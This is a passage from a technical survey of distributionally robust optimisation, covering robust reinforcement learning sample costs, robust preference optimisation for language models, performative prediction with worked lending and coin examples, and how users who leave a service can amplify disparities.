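| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³e²) | 1 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | SA / ((1 − γ)²ρe²) | 0.1 |
| Chi-square, ρ near 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴e²) | 100 |

Under total variation, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, apart from those constants and logarithms. This is probably because the opponent can send a share ρ of cases to the worst state at every step, which reduces the advantage of starting in a good state and makes errors about the distant future matter less. Under chi-square divergence, the opponent can make rare transitions much more common, and rare transitions are hard to estimate. Shi and colleagues proved that the extra samples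 are unavoidable at a radius near 1, but their upper and lower bounds do not fully match at other radii.

A robust learner needs fewer samples here because it estimates a different quantity, the worst-case value, not because it has more information about the environment. Most lenders have past records instead of a simulator. For that setting, Shi and colleagues replace the factor SA with one divided by the frequency of the rarest combination of state and action. If a lender raised limits for late payers in only one record in 10,000, the new factor would be 10,000.

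### Preferences of annotators and users

A language model also chooses actions, because it picks a response to each prompt. Developers often train these models on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to these comparisons without training a separate reward model. It takes the model's log-odds of the first response against the second, subtracts the same quantity for a reference model, and multiplies the difference by a constant β. It treats the result as the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response.

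Users may have different preferences from the annotators. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 20% of the time. A sufficiently flexible model trained with ordinary DPO would fit the average preference of 76%. Its log loss would be 0.39 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. If users are mostly like the minority, the model will serve them badly.

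Group-robust preference optimisation applies group DRO to these comparisons. If the prompt does not identify the user's group, the best fit here gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and both groups have a loss of 0.69. At 50%, DPO leaves the odds between the two answers as they were in the reference model. The minority is better off than before, but the model has learned nothing about answer length. As with lending, ordinary training can fit both groups if the prompt identifies the user's group.

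*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) needs no group labels. It protects only against changes in preferences and treats the prompts and responses as given. The paper argues that developers can control how they collect prompts and responses, but that more data are unlikely to remove the uncertainty in human preferences. Wang and colleagues made a similar choice for outcomes.

For a single comparison, a chi-square ball of radius 0.05 around a preference of 76% runs from about 66% to 86%, and the robust fit is 66%, the value nearest to indifference. This fit makes sense if annotators were careless or their opinions have weakened. It helps less if users have the opposite preference, because the robust fit from a small ball still favours the same answer.

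Prompts can also change, for example when schoolchildren start using a model trained on programmers' questions. *TPO* (2026) builds an ambiguity set with three levels: the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for each prompt and pair of responses. The set is rectangular, so the opponent can first choose the worst preferences for each comparison and then the worst distribution of prompts. This makes training tractable but can also cause the excess caution described earlier. The opponent can shift a group's preferences in a different direction for each prompt, even though a change such as the group coming to prefer shorter answers would shift them together.

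Wasserstein balls are another option. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2025 extensions of DPO and REBEL, a related training method, that guard against the worst preference data within such a ball. The distance that defines the ball can be measured between embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, so that feedback on one answer also affects how the method treats similar ones. The survey lists preferences over whole sequences of actions, such as a long conversation, as an open problem.

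### Changed visits and changed rules

A policy can change the distribution of its data without changing the effect of each action. Suppose that, each month, 10% of up-to-date customers with low limits fall behind, compared with 20% of those with high limits, and half of all late customers catch up. In the long run, 17% of customers are late if everyone has a low limit, and 29% if everyone has a high one. A forecaster comparing the two populations would see a distribution shift, which a decision process model can predict because the transition probabilities for each state and action stay the same and the new policy changes only how often customers visit each state.

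Now suppose that the lender keeps all limits low but starts waiving fees for late customers. Up-to-date customers hear about this and become less careful, so 15% of them fall behind each month instead of 10%. The lender still treats up-to-date customers the same way, but the transition probability from that state has changed. If late customers still catch up at the same rate, the share of customers who are late will eventually settle at 23%. An ordinary decision process would give 17%, because it assumes that the treatment of late customers does not affect how likely others are to become late.

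In Grand-Clément's notation, a policy π has value R(π, P) under transition rules P, and P stays fixed while the designer compares policies. If deploying π changes the rules, its value is R(π, P(π)), the problem that performative reinforcement learning studies. In a robust decision process, an opponent can choose rules in response to π, but always from the same set, so the guarantee holds only if that set contains P(π).

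A policy can affect outcomes without changing the rules that govern them. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a high interest rate makes an applicant more likely to default. In a forecast that ignores the rate, this effect appears as a shift caused by the policy. For a policy that chooses the rate, it is an ordinary effect of an action, and suitably randomised records show its size. If applicants instead close credit cards because they have learned how the lender sets rates, the population changes before the lender takes any action.

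The designer can include such reactions in a decision process by making them part of the state. In the fee example, the state would include the share of customers who know about the waiver, and the transition rules would describe how that knowledge spreads. Those rules would then be fixed again. But the lender would need data on how the whole population responds to different policies. From a million customer records collected under one fee policy, it could learn a great deal about individual customers but almost nothing about what would happen under another policy.

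## Why a fixed ambiguity set fails when the policy causes the shift

Waiving late fees changed how customers behaved, and records from the old fee policy could not show by how much. The same problem arises in plain forecasting, where the mathematics is simpler. Most work on it uses the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, which describes the population's response with a single function.

### The distribution map

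That function is the distribution map D. For each policy θ, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying θ. If a score penalises holding many credit cards, applicants under D(θ) hold fewer cards than they would under a score that ignores cards. If badly served users leave, D(θ) contains fewer of them. The map leaves out external shifts, because D(θ) is the same no matter when θ is deployed.

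Sensitivity measures the strength of the response. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two policies θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. If ε is zero, the population does not respond at all.

In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, applicants want a low predicted risk but prefer to change their features as little as possible. An applicant with adjustable features x picks the new features x′ that minimise θ·x′ + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ, so every applicant moves by the same amount and the sensitivity is exactly ε. If the score adds 0.05 per credit card and ε is 20, each applicant closes one card and the population moves a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1.

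The performative risk of a policy is its risk on the distribution that it produces:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ℓ(z; θ)]

The policy with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. A policy is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data it produces, so a lender that retrains on those data gets the same policy back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea of stability to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if an outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, there is a forecast that remains true after publication.

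A lender can check whether its policy is stable by collecting data under that policy and testing whether another policy fits the data better. This does not establish that the policy is optimal, because the data do not show how applicants would respond to any other policy.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining picks the policy θₜ₊₁ that minimises the risk on D(θₜ), the distribution produced by the previous policy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable policy if

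ε < γ/β

The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards in θ at least as much as (γ/2)‖θ‖² does. It is β-smooth if its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit change in the case or in θ.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Suppose the lender had deployed θ′ instead of θ.

1. The population would differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given policy would differ by at most β times that distance.
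3. By strong convexity, the policy that minimises the risk would differ by at most the change in the gradient divided by γ.

The two retrained policies are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the policies that preceded them. If this factor is below 1, each round brings the lender closer to the stable policy. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the original distance. If the lender has to wait two years for defaults in each round, seven rounds would take fourteen years.

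This result assumes that the lender sees the whole population. When the lender retrains on samples instead, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a small neighbourhood of the stable policy if ε is below γ/(2β) and each round has enough records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that stochastic gradient descent can converge with one new record per deployment whenever ε is below γ/β. A lender that collects more records before each deployment needs fewer deployments but more records in total.

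Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the lender makes a single forecast θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 0.5 and always 1 otherwise. Retraining therefore alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable policy exists. The best forecast is 0.5, with a risk of 0.25.

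No finite ε describes this map, because an arbitrarily small change in θ can reverse every outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps are common in practice. They occur when people act on a threshold, such as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. The jump is largest when many people have the same score. If scores are spread out, a small change in the policy moves only a few people across the threshold.

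When ε is finite but well above γ/β, stable policies can exist but be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a recent proof that finding one is PPAD-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They instead randomise between several policies, and call a mixture stable if no single policy would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generates. For convex losses, a stable mixture can always be found, even if the map is discontinuous.

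Their algorithm needs roughly d log(1/e) deployments for d parameters and a permitted error of e, whereas the number needed by their earlier method grew as a power of 1/e. If ε is at most γ/β, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a single stable policy. If a lender randomised, identical applicants would sometimes receive different scores.

### Stable policies can be the worst ones

When a lender's retraining settles on a stable policy, that policy may still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable policy lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the case. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this distance can be too large to be useful, and that a stable policy can even have the highest performative risk of any policy.

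In their example, every case has the value z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Suppose that β and γ are both 1, ε is 0.75 and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. For data at z, the best policy is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the policy approaches zero. But substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ². This is highest at zero, the stable policy, and lowest at −10 and 10. (The negative values are harmless, since adding a constant to the loss would remove them without changing any comparison.)

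A lender that started at θ = 10, the best policy, and kept retraining would end at the worst one, although each step would look like an improvement. On the data produced by θ = 10, switching to 7.5 appears to lower the risk from −25 to about −28, but once the population responds, the risk rises to −14. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) warns of the same danger for gradient methods that do not account for the shift they cause.

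The distance bound is too loose to be useful here. L is 10, so the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15, but no allowed policy is more than 10 away from zero. In this example, retraining leads to the worst policy whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues prove that below γ/(2β), and under an extra condition on the map, the performative risk is convex. A stable policy then cannot be a peak of the performative risk, but it can still differ from the optimal policy.

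### What coverage now requires

DRO may not avoid these problems, even though it prepares for a shift in advance. As shown earlier, its guarantee also holds for shifts that the policy causes, as long as the new population D(θ) lies in the ambiguity set. However, it is difficult to know whether D(θ) lies in that set.

The set is centred on the lender's records, which come from D(θ₀), the population that responded to the old policy θ₀. If the old score penalised cards, some applicants had already closed theirs. When the lender deploys a new policy θ, the population can move by up to ε‖θ − θ₀‖. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius ρ is therefore certain to contain the new population only if

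‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ρ/ε

Suppose again that ε is 20 and the lender has chosen a radius ρ of one card. The population then stays in the ball only if the weight on cards changes by at most ρ/ε = 1/20 = 0.05. If the lender raises the weight from 0 to 0.08, applicants close 1.6 cards each and the population leaves the ball. For other maps, ε is only an upper limit on the response, so the ball may still contain the population after a larger change, but this isn't guaranteed.

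Other shifts also use up part of the radius. If a recession moves the population by 0.6 cards, only 0.4 cards of the radius remain for the response to the policy, and the weight can change by only 0.02. Sampling error reduces the remaining radius further.

For KL and chi-square balls, ε gives no limit at all, because even a small response can be infinite in these divergences.

The lender also has to choose the radius before training, but the radius it needs depends on the policy that training selects. A similar problem arises in operations research in two-stage planning, where the first decision can change the distribution of what happens in the second stage. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the result as a decision-dependent ambiguity set.

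Even a lender that understood this would struggle to estimate ε. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Applicants may also take years to adapt to each new policy. A lender with records from two policies could divide the distance between the populations by the distance between the parameters. But ε has to bound this ratio for every pair of policies, so the value from one pair could be far too low. It would also include any external shift between the two deployments.

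Parameter distance can overstate how much a policy has changed. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income becomes a thousand times larger, but every forecast stays the same. Two neural networks with very different parameters can also produce identical forecasts, and applicants who see only the forecasts would respond identically to both. The bound ε‖θ − θ₀‖ would then allow for a large shift where none occurs.

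Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative by Mofakhami and co-authors that limits the chi-square divergence between populations to ε times the average squared change in the forecasts. Under this limit, a chi-square ball of radius ρ is certain to contain the shifted population if the average squared change is at most ρ/ε. The limit does not depend on the units of the features, but the lender still has to find ε, and the required radius still depends on the policy.

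### A coin that responds to its forecast

Even if the lender gets the radius right, so that the ambiguity set covers the population's response, DRO can still do worse than ordinary training. A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why. They use it to compare stable and optimal policies and do not apply DRO to it, but doing so takes only a short calculation.

A feature X is either 1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise. The policy forecasts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the loss is squared error. For a lender, X = 1 could mean that an applicant has many cards, and Y = 1 that the applicant defaults. Then θ is how strongly the forecast distinguishes between the two groups, and ε is how strongly the forecasts affect defaults. (Half of all borrowers default when the groups are equally large, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.)

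Let m = μ + εθ, so that applicants with many cards default with probability 1/2 + m. Their average loss is

(1/2 + m)(1/2 − θ)² + (1/2 − m)(1/2 + θ)² = 1/4 − 2mθ + θ²

The other group has the same average loss by symmetry. Substituting μ + εθ for m gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Suppose μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25, and the lender collected its data under θ = 0, when it gave everyone the same forecast. In those data m = 0.2, so ordinary training picks θ = 0.2, which has a performative risk of 0.19. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus a quarter of its previous value, which gives 0.25, then about 0.263, and eventually the stable policy μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267, with a risk of 0.179. The optimal policy is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, with a risk of 0.17.

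For DRO, let the opponent move each group's default probability by up to δ, so that m can be anywhere between μ − δ and μ + δ. For any positive θ, the risk rises as m falls, so the opponent picks μ − δ. The worst-case risk is then

1/4 − 2(μ − δ)θ + θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ − δ, as long as δ is at most μ. With δ = 0.1, DRO picks θ = 0.1 and its worst-case risk is 0.24. After deployment, m is 0.225, which is well inside the set, and the performative risk is 0.215. The guarantee holds, but ordinary training would have had a risk of 0.19.

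The set covers every policy up to θ = δ/ε = 0.4, including the ordinary, stable and optimal policies, so a lack of coverage cannot explain this result. DRO rejects all three because it guards against the two groups becoming more alike, whereas the forecasts make them less alike. The stronger the forecast, the easier the outcomes are to predict. This is good only for forecasting accuracy. Under the optimal policy, the default rate among applicants with many cards rises from 70% to 80%.

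Other forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. We can model this by setting ε to −0.25, so that a stronger forecast makes the two groups more alike. Ordinary training still gives 0.2 because the training data are the same, but the performative risk is now 0.23. The optimal policy is 0.133, with a risk of 0.2233. DRO with δ = 0.05 gives 0.15, with a risk of 0.2238.

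| Policy | Risk if forecasts fulfil themselves (ε = 0.25) | Risk if they defeat themselves (ε = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, θ = 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.2300 |
| Stable policy, θ = 0.267 or 0.16 | 0.179 | 0.2244 |
| Optimal policy, θ = 0.4 or 0.133 | 0.170 | 0.2233 |
| DRO with δ = 0.05, θ = 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.2238 |
| DRO with δ = 0.1, θ = 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.2250 |
| DRO with δ = 0.2, θ = 0 | 0.250 | 0.2500 |

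With self-defeating forecasts and δ = 0.05, DRO does slightly better than the policy that repeated retraining would eventually reach, and it needs only one deployment. But its gain over ordinary training is small and becomes a loss once δ exceeds 0.133.

DRO picks the optimal policy in this case when its radius is 0.067. That policy moves the default probabilities by only 0.033. The best radius is twice this shift because the response adds 0.5θ² to the risk, and the slope of this term is twice what a fixed shift of the same size would give. A lender that measured the response perfectly and used it as the radius would still not get the best policy.

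### An opponent and a population

The coin shows what DRO gets wrong about a population that responds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = risk of θ on the old population + change in that risk when the population responds to θ

The second part can be positive or negative. In the coin example it is −2εθ², which lowers the loss by 0.5θ² if forecasts are self-fulfilling and raises it by the same amount if they are self-defeating. DRO replaces it with 2δθ, which always raises the loss when θ is positive. No ambiguity set that contains the old population can make this term negative, because the worst-case loss over the set is at least the loss on the old population. DRO therefore assumes that the population responds adversely, which can help when it does and hurts when the response is favourable.

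Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, make a similar distinction. They represent self-defeating predictions by the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, as in DRO, and self-fulfilling predictions by the best distribution in such a ball. Choosing a policy for the best distribution is called distributionally favourable optimisation. For the coin with δ = 0.1, it would pick θ = μ + δ = 0.3. If forecasts fulfil themselves, this policy has a risk of 0.175, lower than the stable policy's. If they defeat themselves, its risk is 0.265, and the lender would do better to forecast 50% for everyone.

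The lender therefore needs to know the direction of the response as well as its size. Suppose it thinks ε is equally likely to be 0.25 or −0.25. The average of the two performative risks is 1/4 − 2μθ + θ², the same as the risk on the old data, so ordinary training is best on average. DRO makes sense only if the lender thinks an adverse response is more likely, or cares more about the bad case than the average.

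Some responses resemble an attack. Perdomo and colleagues describe a lender facing strategic applicants as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. DRO has the same order of moves. But applicants try to get low risk scores, whereas DRO selects the distribution that maximises the lender's loss, and these goals only partly overlap.

In the card example, every applicant closes one card, so every score falls by 0.05. A lender that expected this could cancel the effect by adding 0.05 to every score. DRO's opponent, also limited to an average change of one card per applicant, could instead close defaulters' cards and open new ones for repayers, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart. Training against that response could lead the lender to give up useful information about cards needlessly.

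If the lender cannot anticipate the response, robustness may still be worthwhile. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) reports a credit simulation with the same kind of strategic applicants. DRO was more accurate than ordinary training once applicants had responded, but less accurate when they did not respond.

### Enlarging the radius

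Even with the ρ/ε limit, a large enough radius covers every shift the policy can cause if ε is finite and the lender restricts itself to a bounded set of policies. In the coin example, if θ must lie between 0 and 1, no policy can move the default probabilities by more than 0.25, so δ = 0.25 covers every possible response. But DRO with this radius forecasts 50% for everyone. Its guarantee that the risk is at most 0.25 is correct but useless, because a lender with no information about the applicants could get the same risk by forecasting 50%.

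The lender could instead look for the smallest radius that covers the population shift caused by the resulting policy. It would train with a small radius, check whether ε‖θ − θ₀‖ exceeds it, and if so retrain with a larger one. For the coin, this search stops at δ = 0.04 and θ = 0.16, with a worst-case risk of 0.2244. If forecasts are self-defeating, this is the stable policy and its actual risk equals the worst-case risk. If they are self-fulfilling, the actual risk is 0.199, which is lower than with the larger radii but still higher than the 0.19 from ordinary training.

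It is also possible to give each policy its own radius. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a bound that does this:

PR(θ) ≤ risk of θ on D(θ₀) + Lε‖θ − θ₀‖

Minimising the right-hand side would take account of the fact that larger changes in the policy can cause larger shifts. For the coin, changing an outcome changes the loss by 2θ. Using this value for L and the absolute value of ε gives

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 + 2|ε|)θ²

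This equals the performative risk when forecasts are self-defeating, so the lender would pick the optimal policy for that case, θ = 0.133. But if forecasts are self-fulfilling, that policy has a risk of 0.206. If the response is favourable, even a radius that exactly matches the response to every policy leaves the lender worse off than ordinary training would.

Real data suggest that such bounds can also be loose. Rodemann and colleagues illustrated theirs with data on 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. They treated these changes as a response to predictions that decide who receives training, although they had no record of actual predictions. According to their bound, a model retrained on the changed records could have a log loss up to 0.30 higher in the original population than on those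 records. The response accounted for 0.29 of that 0.30. For comparison, a forecast of 50% for everyone has a log loss of 0.69. The bound is large even though few people changed, because it allows for the worst possible response by those who did.

### Smaller parameters and smaller shifts

Another defence is that DRO, like regularisation, often shrinks a model's parameters. A score that puts less weight on cards gives applicants less reason to close them, so the robust policy might cause so little shift that a modest radius is enough. This is true of the coin, where DRO with δ = 0.1 halves θ and so halves the shift.

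However, the coin data came from a policy with θ = 0, so a smaller θ was also closer to the old policy. Coverage depends on the distance from θ₀, not from zero. Suppose the lender's current score already has a weight of 0.05 on cards, and each applicant has closed one in response. If DRO with a radius of 0.5 cards reduces the weight to 0.02, applicants will reopen 0.6 cards each, and the population will leave the ambiguity set. Keeping the old weight would have caused no shift. A larger radius could reduce the weight further and cause a larger shift.

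The lender could penalise the distance from θ₀ instead of the size of θ, as the bound with a separate radius for each policy does. This would limit the shift but also keep the lender close to its old policy, even if that policy was poor. And if the response is favourable, as with the self-fulfilling coin, a smaller shift means higher risk.

DRO can also choose larger parameters. The lender that made a single forecast for everyone raised it from 0.2 to 0.3 to guard against default rates between 10% and 30%. Suppose that higher forecasts lead to higher interest rates, and that each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the default rate. The ordinary forecast of 0.2 leaves the default rate at 20%, with a risk of 0.16, while the robust forecast raises the default rate to 25% and the risk to 0.19.

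This response is self-fulfilling, as in the first coin example, but here it makes outcomes harder to predict because it moves the default rate closer to 50%. The response is also adverse, yet DRO does worse than ordinary training because only the robust forecast causes the shift. The worst-case guarantee of 0.21 still holds. The lender will next record a default rate of 25%, which will look like evidence that its caution was justified. If it then centres a new ambiguity set on those records and retrains, it will raise the forecast further.

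## When badly served users leave

In the previous section's examples, DRO either missed the shift a policy caused or guarded against the wrong one. It can do better when people respond to poor service by leaving. Suppose a speech recogniser often mistranscribes people with a minority accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next version trains on fewer of their recordings and makes even more errors for those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification and show that DRO can prevent it under certain conditions.

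### How a small imbalance grows

Their model runs in rounds. If group k has λₖ users this round and an average loss of Rₖ(θ), its expected size next round is

λₖ × ν(Rₖ(θ)) + bₖ

Here the retention rate ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new users. The service then retrains on everyone present. The distribution of cases within each group never changes, so a policy can change only the groups' sizes. The next population depends on both the current one and the policy, so the distribution map D(θ) is not enough to describe it.

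In the simplest example, users in one group have the value −1 and users in the other have the value 1. The policy is a single number θ, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and the user's value. If the groups are equally large, ordinary training gives θ = 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. With a retention rate of e^(−loss), 37% of each group stays. If the same number of newcomers joins each group, the groups remain equal in size, so equal treatment is a fixed point.

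But this fixed point is unstable. Suppose the group at −1 grows a small fraction δ above its balanced size, while the other group shrinks by the same fraction.

1. The average moves from 0 to −δ, so the larger group's loss falls by about 2δ and the smaller group's rises by about 2δ.
2. Retention rises by a fraction 2δ in the larger group and falls by 2δ in the smaller. Among the users who stay, the imbalance is therefore about 3δ.
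3. Stayers make up 37% of the next round's users and the newcomers are balanced, so the new imbalance is 0.37 × 3δ, or about 1.10δ.

The imbalance therefore grows by about 10% a round. Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test for K groups of equal size with equal losses. The fixed point is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ > K(1 − ν) / (−ν′)

where ∇L lists the slope of each group's loss in θ, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function. The left side measures how strongly retraining trades one group's loss against another's. Here the slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, which gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The right side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4.

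Eventually the policy settles on the larger group's value. The larger group then has no loss and none of its users leave, while the smaller group has a loss of 4 and keeps less than 2% of its users each round. Newcomers keep the smaller group from disappearing, but its share of the population tends to zero.

The problem is worse with absolute error, because ordinary training then produces the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size. No retention function can therefore make the balanced state stable.

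### Keeping every group above a minimum share

With DRO, the opponent can shift weight towards whichever group is further from θ. The best policy in the squared-error example is therefore 0, as long as the ambiguity set includes an even mix of the two groups. A chi-square ball of radius 4 includes that mix until the smaller group falls to about 5% of users. Under this policy, both groups keep 37% of their users each round, and any imbalance shrinks to 37% of its previous size.

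The general argument also works round by round:

1. If every group makes up at least a share α of current users, a ball with the subgroup radius derived earlier contains each group's distribution. The worst-case risk is then a cap on every group's loss.
2. If that cap is low enough, enough members of each group stay to keep its share above α in the next round.
3. A ball of the same radius around the next population therefore contains every group again.

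Every later population is a mixture of the same groups, so the cap applies to it too. Low losses therefore preserve the coverage DRO requires, and the radius never has to grow.

The second step needs a condition. Suppose that every group's retention rate is below ν_max, that the total number of users is at most 1/(1 − ν_max) times the number of newcomers, and that a group makes up a share a of newcomers, where a is greater than α. The group's share stays above α if its retention rate is at least

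1 − (1 − ν_max) × a/α

For example, if α is 20%, a is 30% and ν_max is 90%, the group must keep at least 85% of its users. If it made up barely more than 20% of newcomers, it would have to keep nearly 90%. The theorem therefore relies on a steady supply of new minority users as well as on good service.

A service without group labels cannot check each group's retention. It would have to show that the worst-case risk is low enough to satisfy the condition for every group. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this is hard to verify in practice. The service would need to know the retention function and how many new users join from each unknown group.

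The worst-case risk can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose users leave in proportion to the error rate, and the policy is right 80% of the time for every group. With a chi-square radius of 4, the worst-case error is 100%, because the opponent can put all the weight on the cases the policy gets wrong. The cap then guarantees nothing about retention, even though every group keeps 80% of its users. The cap is more useful when members of the same group have similar losses, as in the example with values of −1 and 1.

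In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that repeated DRO is not guaranteed to converge to a stable policy. In their counterexample, users again have values of 1 and −1, the share with the value 1 is (1 + θ)/2, and repeated DRO alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. But their calculation finds the worst mix for the previous policy and trains on that mix alone, whereas DRO has to choose the new policy against every mix in the set. Since the set includes an even mix, the correct answer is 0 in the first round, and the oscillation never starts. The example shows that the shortcut can oscillate, but the broader objection still stands, because a minimum share for each group does not imply convergence.

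### A simulation and a typing test

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of points that one straight boundary could classify well, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. Each group gained 1,000 users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. Ordinary training began with similar, high accuracy on both groups, but chance fluctuations gave one a small lead. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO, set up for a minimum share of 20%, kept accuracy near 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, DRO classified 75% of the minority correctly.

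The theorem does not guarantee this success. At 80% accuracy, the worst-case error is already 100%, so the service could not have used the formal condition to predict that the minority would stay.

The second experiment used autocomplete, which suggests the next word as someone types. The researchers took 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They trained two simple language models on each of five mixes of the dialects, one with ordinary training and one with DRO. Crowdworkers then retyped ten tweets in one dialect using suggestions from one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. There were 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of model and dialect.

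The researchers used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix of training data, and then simulated the rounds. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight decline for the majority.

The study simulated the dynamics from survey answers and did not observe anyone leaving a service. The workers also copied tweets assigned to them, regardless of their own dialect. Small errors in the retention estimates could matter a great deal because they compound. With constant arrivals b and retention ν, a group's size settles at b/(1 − ν), so a rise in retention from 0.7 to 0.85 doubles it. If people who say they would stop using a service often keep using it, the simulation overstates the benefit of DRO.

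Unexpectedly, the minority was more satisfied than the majority under DRO. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words. The training loss did not capture this preference, so it was an imperfect measure of what makes people stay.

### Whom the guarantee protects

Departures in this model benefit the service in one sense, because they remove the people it serves worst. In the squared-error example, ordinary training ends with an average loss near zero, while DRO keeps it at 1. With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, the population settles at about 3,160 under DRO but grows without limit under ordinary training, because members of the favoured group stop leaving. Judged only by average loss or total number of users, the unequal outcome is better for the service.

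DRO succeeds here by a different standard, since it aims to protect every group. But it protects each group's share of the population, not its size. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) point out in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* that every group could shrink towards zero at the same rate without creating any disparity.

The argument also depends on three features of the model. The policy changes only the sizes of the groups, people leave because of the same loss that training measures, and a better policy can reduce the loss of the worst-served group. DRO can fail if any of these is missing.

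### When the groups themselves change

Suppose a speech recogniser works perfectly for 60 of 100 minority users and fails for the other 40, who leave. The 60 who remain have zero loss, so the group now appears well served. DRO's opponent can add weight only to people in the data, not to the 40 who left. This problem does not arise in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, because departures never change the mix of people within a group.

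Chen and colleagues simulated departures of this kind. A user who received a correct prediction stayed, one who received a wrong prediction usually left, and the service lost access to the data of those who left. At the start, 60% of potential users in the majority and 40% in the minority took part. By the end, minority participation had fallen to 32% with ordinary training and 28% with DRO. On census income data, minority participation ended at 29% with both methods. On COMPAS, DRO did worse, ending at 18% compared with 27% for ordinary training.

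Chen and colleagues put a separate ball around each group and enlarged it as participation fell, so this is not a direct test of the original method. They blame methods that optimise one round at a time. Their own method, which plans ahead using an estimated model of departures, kept 92% of the minority on synthetic data but only 32% on the income data.

People who stay can also change. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019), members of a badly served subgroup may try to change their features. The paper proves that, under several common fairness rules, slow changes of this kind can widen the gap between group sizes faster than if the features stayed fixed.

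### When people leave for other reasons

Loan applicants may care more about being approved than about the accuracy of the lender's forecast. Suppose that in every round 60% of applicants in one group and 30% in another would repay. The lender approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors and DRO has nothing to improve. But if approved applicants return and rejected ones do not, the groups keep 60% and 30% of their members each round. With 1,000 newcomers per group per round, they settle at 2,500 and about 1,430 applicants, and the second group's share falls from half to 36%.

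Zhang and colleagues show that equalising losses keeps each group's share in line with its arrivals when losses drive departures, but may not when something else does. To keep the shares in line here, the lender would have to equalise approval rates, which it could do only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would default. A service therefore needs evidence of why a group's members leave before it uses DRO to retain them.

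### When the worst loss cannot be reduced

Suppose some users have such poor microphones that no speech recogniser can get their error rate below 50%, while other users have an error rate of 10%. Optimising for the worst-served group cannot help the first group, whose members keep leaving. It may even hurt the other users, because the worst-case objective stays the same if their error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

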